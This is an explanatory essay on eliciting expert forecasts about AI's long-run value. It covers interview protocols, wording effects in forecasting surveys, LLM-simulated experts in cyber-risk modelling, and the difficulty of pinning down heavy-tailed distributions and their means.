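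When an item's sign is uncertain, averaging its value ratios with other items can mislead, even if its average value is positive. Suppose A is worth 10 for certain, and B is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. B is worth 1 on average, so A is worth 10 times B's average value. But the ratio of A to B is either 3.3 or −10, which averages to −3.3. If B could also be very close to zero, the ratio could be arbitrarily large in either direction.

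Experts can still give ratios between outcomes that share a sign. An expert could say how many times worse extinction would be than a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or how many times better one good future would be than another. To compare gains with losses, the interviewer needs a question that includes both, such as a gamble of the kind Forethought uses to value futures. If an expert would be indifferent between keeping the world as it is and taking a 90% chance of some gain with a 10% chance of some loss, then 0.9 times the gain equals 0.1 times the loss, so the loss is nine times as large as the gain.

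## Interview protocols and the effect of wording

People usually work out a percentile only when asked for one, so the order of the questions, the examples and even the answer box can change the result. Risk analysts have developed interview protocols to limit these effects. The best known are Delphi, SHELF and IDEA, and their steps are easiest to understand as responses to errors that psychologists had already measured.

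### Anchoring, overconfidence and deference

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

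Expertise doesn't remove the anchoring effect. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale let estate agents inspect a house and gave them information packs with different asking prices. Agents who saw higher asking prices gave higher valuations, though few of them named the asking price as a main consideration.

Overconfidence here means giving ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Out of 1,000 answers, about 20 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

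Deference is a problem in groups. If a famous professor speaks first, the others may move towards the professor's estimate without hearing a good argument for it. The group then seems to agree, and the analyst never learns what the quieter members knew.

### How the protocols question experts

In the 1950s, researchers at RAND developed Delphi, the method used in the 272-expert survey of AI risks, mainly to keep experts from deferring to each other. A coordinator questions each expert separately and sends everyone a summary without names. The experts then revise their answers, for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Nobody knows which estimate came from a senior expert, so a junior one can disagree with it without repercussions.

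However, the summary can become an anchor. In an early RAND exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The largest estimate was 100 times the smallest at first, but only about twice the smallest by the end. There was no true answer to check the estimates against, so the exercise shows that Delphi can produce agreement, but not that the agreed number was accurate. The same would be true of a panel that converged on the value of advanced AI.

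The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. A facilitator first defines the quantity, circulates a summary of the evidence and gives the experts a practice question. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by the median and the quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles). The limits come first because a person who starts with a central estimate tends to anchor on it and adjust too little in either direction.

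The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group, who discuss why they differ. The group then has to agree on one distribution. To do this, they ask what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing everyone's estimates and hearing the discussion, rather than voting or averaging their estimates. Experts can accept the observer's distribution without giving up their own views, which makes agreement easier. Finally, the facilitator points out what the agreed curve implies, such as a 5% chance of exceeding some value, and asks whether the group accepts it.

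This discussion takes place face to face, so the facilitator has to keep senior members from dominating. It is also harder to work out what the imaginary observer would believe when the quantity is the value of AI's effects. If half the group expects a great gain and the other half a great loss, a sensible observer's distribution would have two peaks, but a group trying to agree may move towards a single peak near zero that matches nobody's view. An observer can be impartial about evidence, but it isn't clear what an impartial view would be on whether extinction deprives future generations of anything.

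IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The experts first investigate the question and answer it alone. They then discuss their estimates and reasons, often online, to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. Each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the analyst combines these mathematically. The experts don't have to reach agreement, so they gain little by giving in to one another.

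IDEA asks for each quantity in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, in percent, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

A more traditional interviewer would set the confidence level and ask for, say, an 80% range. In IDEA, the expert chooses the range first and then states how confident they are that it contains the true value. The analyst then converts everyone's ranges to one confidence level, usually by scaling them in proportion. For a best guess B, a lowest value L, a stated confidence C and a target confidence S, the new lower limit is B − (B − L) × S/C. The same rule applies to the upper limit.

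Stretching an expert's range to a higher confidence level works badly for quantities that span orders of magnitude. Suppose an expert is 50% confident that the size of a gain is between 1 and 100 units, with a best guess of 10. Converting this to a 90% range multiplies each distance from the best guess by 1.8, which gives a range from −6.2 to 172, although a gain can't have a negative size. Stretching the logarithms instead gives a range from 0.16 to 631, so the same answers produce an upper limit more than three times as high.

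### Whether the steps help

The four-step question has some experimental support. In 2010, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues reported three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 participants, in which epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists predicted disease rates or the sizes of marine invertebrate populations. After conversion to 80% ranges, the four-step answers contained the true value 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in most earlier research. Two of the studies also compared the four-step question with a three-step version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step version did better, but the estimated advantage was moderate and very uncertain.

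A likely explanation is that people give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level the interviewer requests, as Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen found in 2005. When asked how sure they were of their own "90%" ranges, people sometimes answered 50% or less. Someone who can't widen a range when asked may still know that it is too narrow, and the fourth question lets them say so.

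The invented expert gave a 10th percentile of 1 and a 90th percentile of 900 for losses. If this 80% range has a hit rate of only 68% and the misses fall evenly on both sides, the chance of a loss above 900, given a loss, is 16% rather than 10%. The overall chance of such a loss rises from 2.5% to 4%.

Studies also support the group stages. In a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of first answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 by asking 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 quantities about the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both, partly by removing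 ambiguity in the questions.

All these tests used quantities that someone could soon measure, in fields where experts get regular feedback on their judgment. The protocols probably still help experts estimate the long-run value of AI, since anchoring and deference don't depend on the subject, but the experts' ranges might not reach 68%.

### Percentages, odds and examples

A careful protocol can still produce poor answers if the format of the question suggests them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction when asked for a percentage. When the question asked for odds instead and gave different example probabilities, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

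The format and the examples both changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The format could matter because people asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers, so someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1% or 5%. Odds make it as easy to write one in a million as one in a hundred. Examples can also act as anchors, and respondents can infer from them what kind of number the researchers think is reasonable.

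Neither the lower nor the higher number is good evidence of what the public believes, because most respondents had probably never put a probability on extinction and took what guidance they could from the question. But the difference between the two numbers greatly affects an expected value. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units, it lowers the mean by 50 units at a probability of 5% and by less than 0.0001 units at 1 in 15 million.

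Experts are probably less exposed to this, because many have thought about the risk for years, know other people's estimates and can tell 1% from 0.001%. But they can still be influenced. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' final median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%. One participant, who had answered 22%, suspected that others were reluctant to go above the 10% that the material attributed to Toby Ord because that figure looked like the extreme position.

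The list can't explain everything, because the tournament's superforecasters had the same material and ended with a median of 0.38%. They may be better at ignoring anchors, but they also differed from the experts in other ways. For example, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

An interviewer can easily test whether the response format affects the answers by asking half the panel for percentages and the other half for odds. With a single expert, the interviewer can ask in one format, ask again later in the other, and discuss any difference. If examples are necessary, they should range from common events to extremely rare ones.

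### A vote share reported as a probability

Wording can also mislead the people who write up the answers. In its first wave, the LEAP panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Panelists then estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert estimated that 23% would choose rapid progress, but Murphy and colleagues first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario.

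titotal separates the questions that this confused. One could ask how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other scenario, or what share of the panel will choose it. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of settling on "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel settles on "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%, well above the expert's own probability.

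If 90% and 20% are the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case, the expected share is also 36%. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring, which uses squared error and so rewards people for reporting their mean, though few people work this out in the middle of a survey. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%, because progress probably won't be rapid.

The same reported share can reflect very different forecasts by the expert. If the expert thinks, as before, that 90% of panelists would recognize rapid progress and 20% would see it where there was none, an expected share of 23% implies a 4% chance of rapid progress. If the expert instead puts those figures at 60% and 10%, the same share implies a 26% chance. An answer's expected share also differs from its chance of being the most popular choice. Someone sure that the vote will split into 30% slow,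 48% moderate and 22% rapid should give "rapid" a share of 22% but almost no chance of coming first.

titotal thinks the question was easy to misread because it ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what it was asking for. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted to misreading it. The report's own footnote described yet another version, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. Nobody can now tell which respondents answered which question, so correcting the report's wording doesn't fully rescue the number.

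The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The institute defended asking about a future vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, while a vote gives a definite result to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that panelist expects colleagues to say, and that the error does not greatly affect the report's main findings.

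titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but doubts that one question can separate the two opinions. A forecaster who answers 50% might trust the panel and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or might think the panelists will choose at random. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel's vote. The direct question would show what people believe, and the others would provide something to score. This is sound advice for questions about value too, since a future panel's verdict may be the only thing anyone can score.

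Later surveys have asked for probabilities. Karger and Kuusela (2026) used the same kind of scenarios in a survey on AI's economic effects, and asked how likely each was to be an expert panel's most common choice. The average for rapid progress was 14% among economists and 16% among AI experts. Both are lower than LEAP's 23%, but different people answered at a different time, so the wording may not be the reason. Karger and Kuusela also told respondents the earlier panel's average of 22.3%, which gave them an anchor. In its eighth LEAP wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. This answer is a probability, but it still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

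Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, raised another problem in a comment on titotal's post. Even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A respondent who expects less than that has no lower scenario to choose. Others may treat "slow" as the baseline and raise their forecasts to match.

### Experts and language models on cybercrime

The nonprofit SaferAI recently used IDEA to help estimate how much more damage criminals and hostile states would do with AI's help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing to espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts estimate how these factors would change if attackers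 had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task, then repeat this for harder tasks.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the models, ransomware attacks on small companies. Answering every question for that model would have required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range, a confidence level and reasons. The researchers reduced the number by leaving out factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI. The experts answered alone, met in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered alone again.

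Murray and colleagues had no true values with which to calculate hit rates, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation might indicate overconfidence, or the expert might have known something the others didn't. Some answers were plainly odd. One expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

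For the other eight models, the researchers simulated the experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different skills and had it answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers dropped the second round because it had made little difference in early trials.

Only the ransomware model allowed a comparison between people and language models. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human answers sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' answers did, and nobody knows which were closer to the truth.

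The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were accurate, because all five personas came from the same language model and share its training and blind spots. They sometimes predicted less extra risk from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve an easier task, even though their instructions said the first AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

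The simulated experts' ranges caused a further problem. For quantities, the researchers fitted a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If a is 1, m is 2 and b is 100, the mean is about 18. Lowering b to 10 reduces the mean to about 3. The simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrower, more symmetric one, which could lower the expected harm even when their best guess hardly moved. In two of the nine models, current AI appeared to reduce the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow ranges and partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers.

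They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up through a chain of effects, such as labor market disruption. Much of AI's net value, good or bad, may consist of effects like these.

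The human experts' answers for ransomware implied a heavy upper tail. The mean total risk was above the 75th percentile, and the tail grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable. The simulated experts' answers showed no such pattern. But even the human figures may be poor guides to the worst cases, because the experts were estimating their uncertainty about average values, and people find extreme events hard to judge by intuition. Murray and colleagues think that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail. They recommend modeling it separately, and note that officials may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

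## What a few percentiles leave open about the tails

An interviewer usually collects three percentiles, often the 5th, 50th and 95th, and an analyst then fits a curve through them. Sensible curves through the same three points would all have nearly the same mean for adult height, but they can have very different means for a quantity that spans several orders of magnitude.

### The same percentiles with different means

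Suppose an expert estimates the size of a gain, giving a 5th percentile of 0.01, a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 100. The top 5% of the probability lies above 100, so it contributes at least 0.05 × 100 = 5 to the mean. The 45% between the median and the 95th percentile contributes at least 0.45. The mean is therefore at least about 5.5, but the percentiles set no upper limit on it.

To estimate the mean, the analyst might fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Here the middle is ln 1 = 0 and the 95th percentile is ln 100 = 4.605, so the standard deviation σ is 4.605/1.645 = 2.80. The mean of a lognormal is its median times e^(σ²/2), which here is e^3.92, or about 50.

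Only about 6.2 of the mean of 50.4 comes from values below the 95th percentile, the range that the expert described. This is 50.4 × Φ(1.645 − 2.80) = 50.4 × 0.124, where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. The other 44 or so comes from the shape of the lognormal above 100, which the analyst chose.

The analyst could equally keep the lognormal up to 100 and attach a Pareto (power-law) tail from there. The chance of exceeding a value x above 100 is then 0.05 × (100/x)^α. The average value beyond 100 is 100 × α/(α − 1), so the tail adds 5α/(α − 1) to the mean. With an exponent α of 2, the mean is 6.2 + 10, or about 16. With an exponent of 1.1, it is 6.2 + 55, or about 61. With an exponent of exactly 1, the values between 100 and 1,000 add 11.5, and so does every further tenfold range, so the mean is infinite, as it is for any smaller exponent.

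| Shape above 100 | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 224 | 707 | 16 |
| Lognormal | 674 | 5,720 | 50 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 432 | 3,504 | 61 |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 500 | 5,000 | Infinite |

All four rows are consistent with everything the expert said. The last distribution has an infinite mean even though its 99th and 99.9th percentiles are lower than the lognormal's.

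A distribution can have an infinite mean even if every possible outcome is finite. The average then never settles as more draws are added, because sooner or later one draw is large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones combined. This is easy to miss in a simulation, because any finite sample has a finite average.

Some real quantities seem to behave this way. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) studied the death tolls of major pandemics over about 2,500 years and found an extremely heavy tail, in which the few largest events carry most of the statistical information. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts the tail exponent well below 1 for both pandemics and wars.

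### When gains and losses both have heavy tails

Asking for the sign first leaves two tails to estimate, one for gains and one for losses. The invented expert gave a 60% chance of a gain and a 25% chance of a loss, with 90th percentiles of 100 for the size of the gain and 900 for the size of the loss. Lognormal curves gave this expert an overall mean of about −224. Replacing those curves with Pareto tails beyond the 90th percentiles gives quite different results.

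| Exponent for gains | Exponent for losses | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −45 |
| 1.1 | 2 | +9 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −194 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −248 |

Even the sign of the mean depends on two exponents that nobody asked about.

If only the losses have an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is minus infinity. If both tails do, the mean is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. It isn't zero even when gains and losses are equally likely and their sizes follow the same distribution, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of where to cut off each tail. Suppose both sizes follow the last row of the first table. An analyst who ignores everything beyond a million on either side gets a mean of zero. One who ignores losses beyond a million and gains beyond ten million gets +5.8, and one who does the reverse gets −5.8. Moving all the limits further out by the same factor doesn't shrink the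 difference.

An undefined mean is probably worse for a decision-maker than an infinite one, which at least has a sign.

### Ways to pin down the tail

The simplest remedy is to bound the quantity, since any bounded quantity has a finite mean. A count of deaths among people now alive can't exceed about eight billion, and a scale that runs from the worst feasible future to the best has limits by construction. However, the bound may then determine the mean.

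| Largest possible value | Mean with exponent 1 | Mean with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand | 34 | 101 |
| A million | 57 | 1,001 |
| A trillion | 126 | 1,000,001 |

If the exponent is 1, an error of several orders of magnitude in the upper bound is tolerable. If it is 0.5, the mean grows with the square root of the bound, so an analyst can't defend the mean without defending the bound. Taleb points out that analysts treat many quantities with a very high upper bound, such as the number of victims of a catastrophe, as if they were unbounded.

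The interviewer could instead ask for more extreme percentiles, such as the 99th and the 99.9th. This would narrow the range of plausible curves and certainly separate an exponent of 2 from the others in the first table. But it wouldn't reliably separate a mean of 50 from an infinite one, because the expert would have to tell a 99th percentile of 674 from one of 500. People whose 98% ranges miss the truth more than 40% of the time, as in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment, can't do this. However many percentiles the expert gives, some probability lies beyond the last one, and its contribution to the mean has no upper limit.

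Another approach is to ask, "Given that the value exceeds 100, how far above 100 would you expect it to be?" An expert who answers with a median is giving another percentile. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, show that the median of the outcomes beyond the 95th percentile is the 97.5th percentile. The question may still be easier to answer, since the expert can imagine that the extreme event has happened.

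It also helps to repeat the question, using each answer as the next threshold. Under a power law, the median beyond any threshold is the threshold times 2^(1/α), so the ratio between them stays the same however high the threshold is. With an exponent of 1, an expert who starts at 100 would answer 200, then 400, then 800. With the lognormal, the answers would be 242, 531 and 1,089, and the ratio would fall from 2.4 to 2.2 to 2.1. A steady ratio therefore suggests a power law, and a falling one suggests a thinner tail. However, the implied mean is very sensitive to the answers. Under a power law, a first answer of 141 implies a mean of 16, 188 implies 61, and 200 implies an infinite mean, yet few people could justify answering 188 rather than 200.

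Asking for the average beyond 100 rather than the median is closer to what the analyst needs, but an average can hide the worst case. In an example like one from Kou and Peng, values beyond 100 usually average 200, but there is a 1% chance of 10,200 instead. The overall average beyond 100 is 300. It is still 300 if the exceptional value is 1,000,200 and its chance is 0.01%. The expert would give the same answer in both cases, although the second includes a disaster about a hundred times as large.

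Analysts can also use a more flexible family of curves. The best known is probably the metalog, which Thomas Keelin introduced in 2016. It describes a distribution by a formula for its percentiles, with as many adjustable terms as the expert has given answers, so it can usually pass through all of them exactly. In the version for positive quantities, the formula gives the logarithm of the value. With percentiles of 0.01, 1 and 100, it reduces to

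ln x = 1.564 × ln(y/(1 − y)),

where y is the probability of a value below x. For large x, this is a power law with an exponent of 1/1.564, or 0.64, so the mean is infinite. An analyst who switched from a lognormal to a metalog to get a better fit would change the mean from 50 to infinity, although both curves fit all three answers perfectly. Flexibility in the middle of a distribution doesn't add any information about its ends.

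A mixture of body and tail at least makes the assumption about the tail visible, so people can argue about it. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests this for workplaces that replace a human or mechanical step with AI, such as a warehouse where an AI-driven robot picks the goods. With probability 1 − ε, the time or cost of the task follows a distribution familiar from older machines. With a small probability ε, it follows a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, whose shape parameter ξ is the inverse of the exponent α. For lack of data, experts choose both ε and ξ by judgment, and the analyst revises them as records of failures build up. Those records might arrive within months in a warehouse, but for the long-run value of AI, ξ would remain a judgment.

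An expert who is unsure of the exponent shouldn't give a single best guess. Someone who thinks 1.1 and 2 are equally likely might offer the midpoint, 1.55, which makes the tail's contribution to the running example about 14. The correct contribution is 32.5, the average of 55 (for an exponent of 1.1) and 10 (for an exponent of 2). As Taleb shows, uncertainty about the exponent always raises the expected payoff from a power-law tail, and raises it more the closer the exponent is to 1. Even a 1% chance of an exponent of 1 or less makes the mean infinite again.

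None of these remedies produces a trustworthy mean if the answers don't determine one. It is probably best to ask the repeated "how far above?" question, agree on a defensible bound, and report the mean for several exponents.

### Whether outcomes could show who is right

Suppose two experts agree on every percentile up to the 95th and disagree only about the tail exponent. One way to try to settle this is to grade their forecasts against what happens. Statisticians grade forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Two such rules are common for full distributions, and in both a lower score is better.

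The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where y is the value that occurred and f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave it. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was no greater than x and 0 if it was greater. In other words, it treats the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction at every possible threshold and adds up the squared errors. If a forecaster is certain of a single value, the CRPS is just the distance between that value and the outcome.

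The logarithmic score penalizes errors about rare events much more heavily than squared error does. Suppose a yes-or-no event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster gives it 0.01%. Under squared error, the forecaster's expected penalty is only 1% higher than if they had given the correct probability. Under the logarithmic score, it is 65% higher. The logarithmic score is therefore a better incentive to take small probabilities seriously, though its penalty is infinite if something the forecaster called impossible happens.

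The CRPS is proper only for distributions with finite means. If the true mean is infinite, the expected CRPS is infinite for every forecast, so an honest forecaster can expect no better score than a careless one. The CRPS therefore can't be used in the case that the two experts disagree about.

A more general problem is that, under every proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score as close as you like to that of the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* by mixing the true distribution with a tiny share, λ, of one with a heavier tail. However small λ is, the heavier component dominates far enough out, so the mixture has the heavier tail. But the mixture's expected score approaches the true distribution's as λ shrinks to zero.

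In the running example, suppose the true distribution has an exponent of 2 and a mean of 16. A forecaster reports a mixture that puts 99.9999% of the weight on the true distribution and the remaining millionth on one with an exponent of 0.5, which makes the forecast's mean infinite. The forecast's density is never less than 99.9999% of the true density, so its logarithmic score is never more than about one millionth worse than the true distribution's. Telling the two apart would take at least on the order of a million outcomes.

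Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no scoring rule can reward people for honestly reporting the exponent itself. Some other quantities that can't be scored alone can be scored together with another quantity, as the average loss beyond a percentile can be with the percentile. This doesn't work for the exponent, even with any finite list of well-behaved scorable quantities. But they add that people usually want the exponent only as a step towards a high percentile or an average beyond one, and these are easier to assess.

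Some statisticians have tried to get around the problem by giving more weight to errors in the tail, but the theorem covers weighted scores too. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, proved that using several scoring rules at once doesn't help either. They propose checking the tail directly, in two parts, for some high threshold:

- **Occurrence.** Add up the forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold, and compare the total with the number of times the outcome did so. The ratio should be close to 1.
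- **Severity.** For each outcome above the threshold, find its percentile in the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. These percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

Both parts are necessary because a forecaster can be right about how often floods happen but badly underestimate how deep they are, or the other way round.

Allen and colleagues compared two ways of correcting raw forecasts, using 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. One used a logistic distribution, which has light tails, and the other used a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have heavy tails. The logistic version had a slightly better average score (CRPS), by about 1%, but its tails were far too light, so its forecasts of extreme rain were unreliable. The other version looked well calibrated in the tail on the diagnostic plots, though it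 failed some of the formal tests. Someone choosing by average score alone would have picked the logistic version, which was the wrong one for flood warnings.

The highest threshold in this study was 15 millimetres a day, at about the 99.5th percentile, with roughly 400 outcomes above it. There will be only one transition to advanced AI, so nobody can run the same check on forecasts of its value. Researchers could run it on smaller quantities that recur, such as the losses from individual AI-related cyberattacks. They would learn whether an expert generally puts too little probability in the tails, but not whether the same expert is right about outcomes a million times larger.

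### Yes-or-no forecasts and open-ended payoffs

Most of the evidence that some people are good at forecasting comes from yes-or-no questions. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, have argued for years over whether success on such questions is any evidence of skill at forecasting heavy-tailed quantities. They wrote a joint paper in 2013 and now disagree about what it said. Their latest exchange began when Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, used COVID-19 to argue against point forecasts for quantities such as pandemic deaths, and called the superforecasting approach to tail risk a "masquerade".

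Taleb's case rests on an identity. Let P(x) be the chance that a quantity exceeds x. The contribution to the mean from values above a threshold K is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

A yes-or-no forecast gives only P(K), which determines only the first term. In the running example with K = 100, the first term is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for every row of the first table. The second term is 5 with an exponent of 2, about 39 for the lognormal, 50 with an exponent of 1.1, and infinite with an exponent of 1. Four forecasters who each believe a different row would all give a 5% chance of exceeding 100, so they would always get identical scores on that question.

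In their 2023 paper, Taleb and his co-authors add that a small error in a probability can mean a huge error in the size of the outcome. Under a power law with exponent α, the threshold that has a given chance of being exceeded is proportional to that chance raised to the power −1/α. If the chance is 0.5% rather than 1%, the threshold is 1.4 times as high when α is 2, but four times as high when α is 0.5. When the probability is uncertain, the expected threshold can be infinite.

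Taleb's earlier paper describes how Morgan Stanley expected a real estate "collapse" in 2007 and arranged its positions to profit from one. But the bank hadn't allowed for how much collapses can vary in size. Its positions gained from a mild fall in prices and lost heavily from a severe one, so it lost billions even though it had correctly predicted a collapse.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the forecasting tournaments were not designed to estimate tails. US intelligence agencies funded them to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the organizers chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting program's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals and the official control group. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the methods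 probably help less as events become rarer, but nobody has tested at what point they stop helping.

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb's own position requires probability judgments. Taleb favours strong precautions against risks that could spread through a whole system, but accepts that some claims of such risk are frivolous. To tell which ones are, he has to judge how likely they are. Without such judgments, anybody with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if briefings on early warning signs had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. For tails, they recommend eliciting full distributions and using the logarithmic score.

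Taleb and colleagues answer that decisions should depend on the shape of the whole distribution. They ask what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%, and conclude that skill at predicting P(K) "provides no information" about the expected payoff.

That conclusion is too strong. The second term of their identity is made up of probabilities of exceeding higher thresholds, so a forecaster who was reliable at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on would gradually fill in the integral. A dozen thresholds would already rule out many tails, although Taleb is right that matching an open-ended payoff exactly would take an infinite series of bets. The difficulty is that, as Tetlock and colleagues admit, a track record exists only for the lower thresholds, where events are common enough to score.

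The dispute also matters less for some AI questions than for others. Human extinction is close to a yes-or-no event, with no mild version, so once someone has chosen a unit and decided how bad extinction would be, they only need to estimate its probability. That isn't true of an "AI catastrophe" or a "very good outcome", which can vary in how bad or good they are.

### Infinite expected losses in climate economics

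Economists had a similar argument about climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) presented what became known as the dismal theorem. Under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of providing for the future is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

The heavy tail in this theorem comes from not knowing the standard deviation of an ordinary bell curve. Suppose the growth of consumption between now and the distant future follows a bell curve, and people have to estimate its standard deviation from a limited number of observations. To make a prediction, they have to average over all the standard deviations that might be true, including a few very large ones. The result is a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. With a known standard deviation, the chance of a result six standard deviations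 below the mean is about one in a billion. With a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to roughly ten observations, the chance of a result six units below the mean is about one in 15,000. More data make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law with any finite number of observations.

The second ingredient is the value of an extra unit of consumption to people who have very little. In Weitzman's model, this value is C^−η, where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk, so it grows without limit as C approaches zero. Because the bell curve described the logarithm of consumption, the value grows exponentially down the tail, while the probability falls only as a power. Their product keeps growing, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite for any η above zero. Taken literally, the model implies that people today should give up almost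 everything they have to guarantee one more unit to the future.

Weitzman doesn't take the infinite result literally. He gets a finite one by limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, using a number similar to the value that economists place on a human life but applied to civilization or the natural world. His conclusions then depend heavily on that number, which is presumably very large and nobody knows how to set. As an illustration, he gives a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he calls crude and unscientific. To get them, he averaged the upper 5% limits from 22 published studies, which gave 7°C, and then allowed for extra greenhouse gases from thawing soils.

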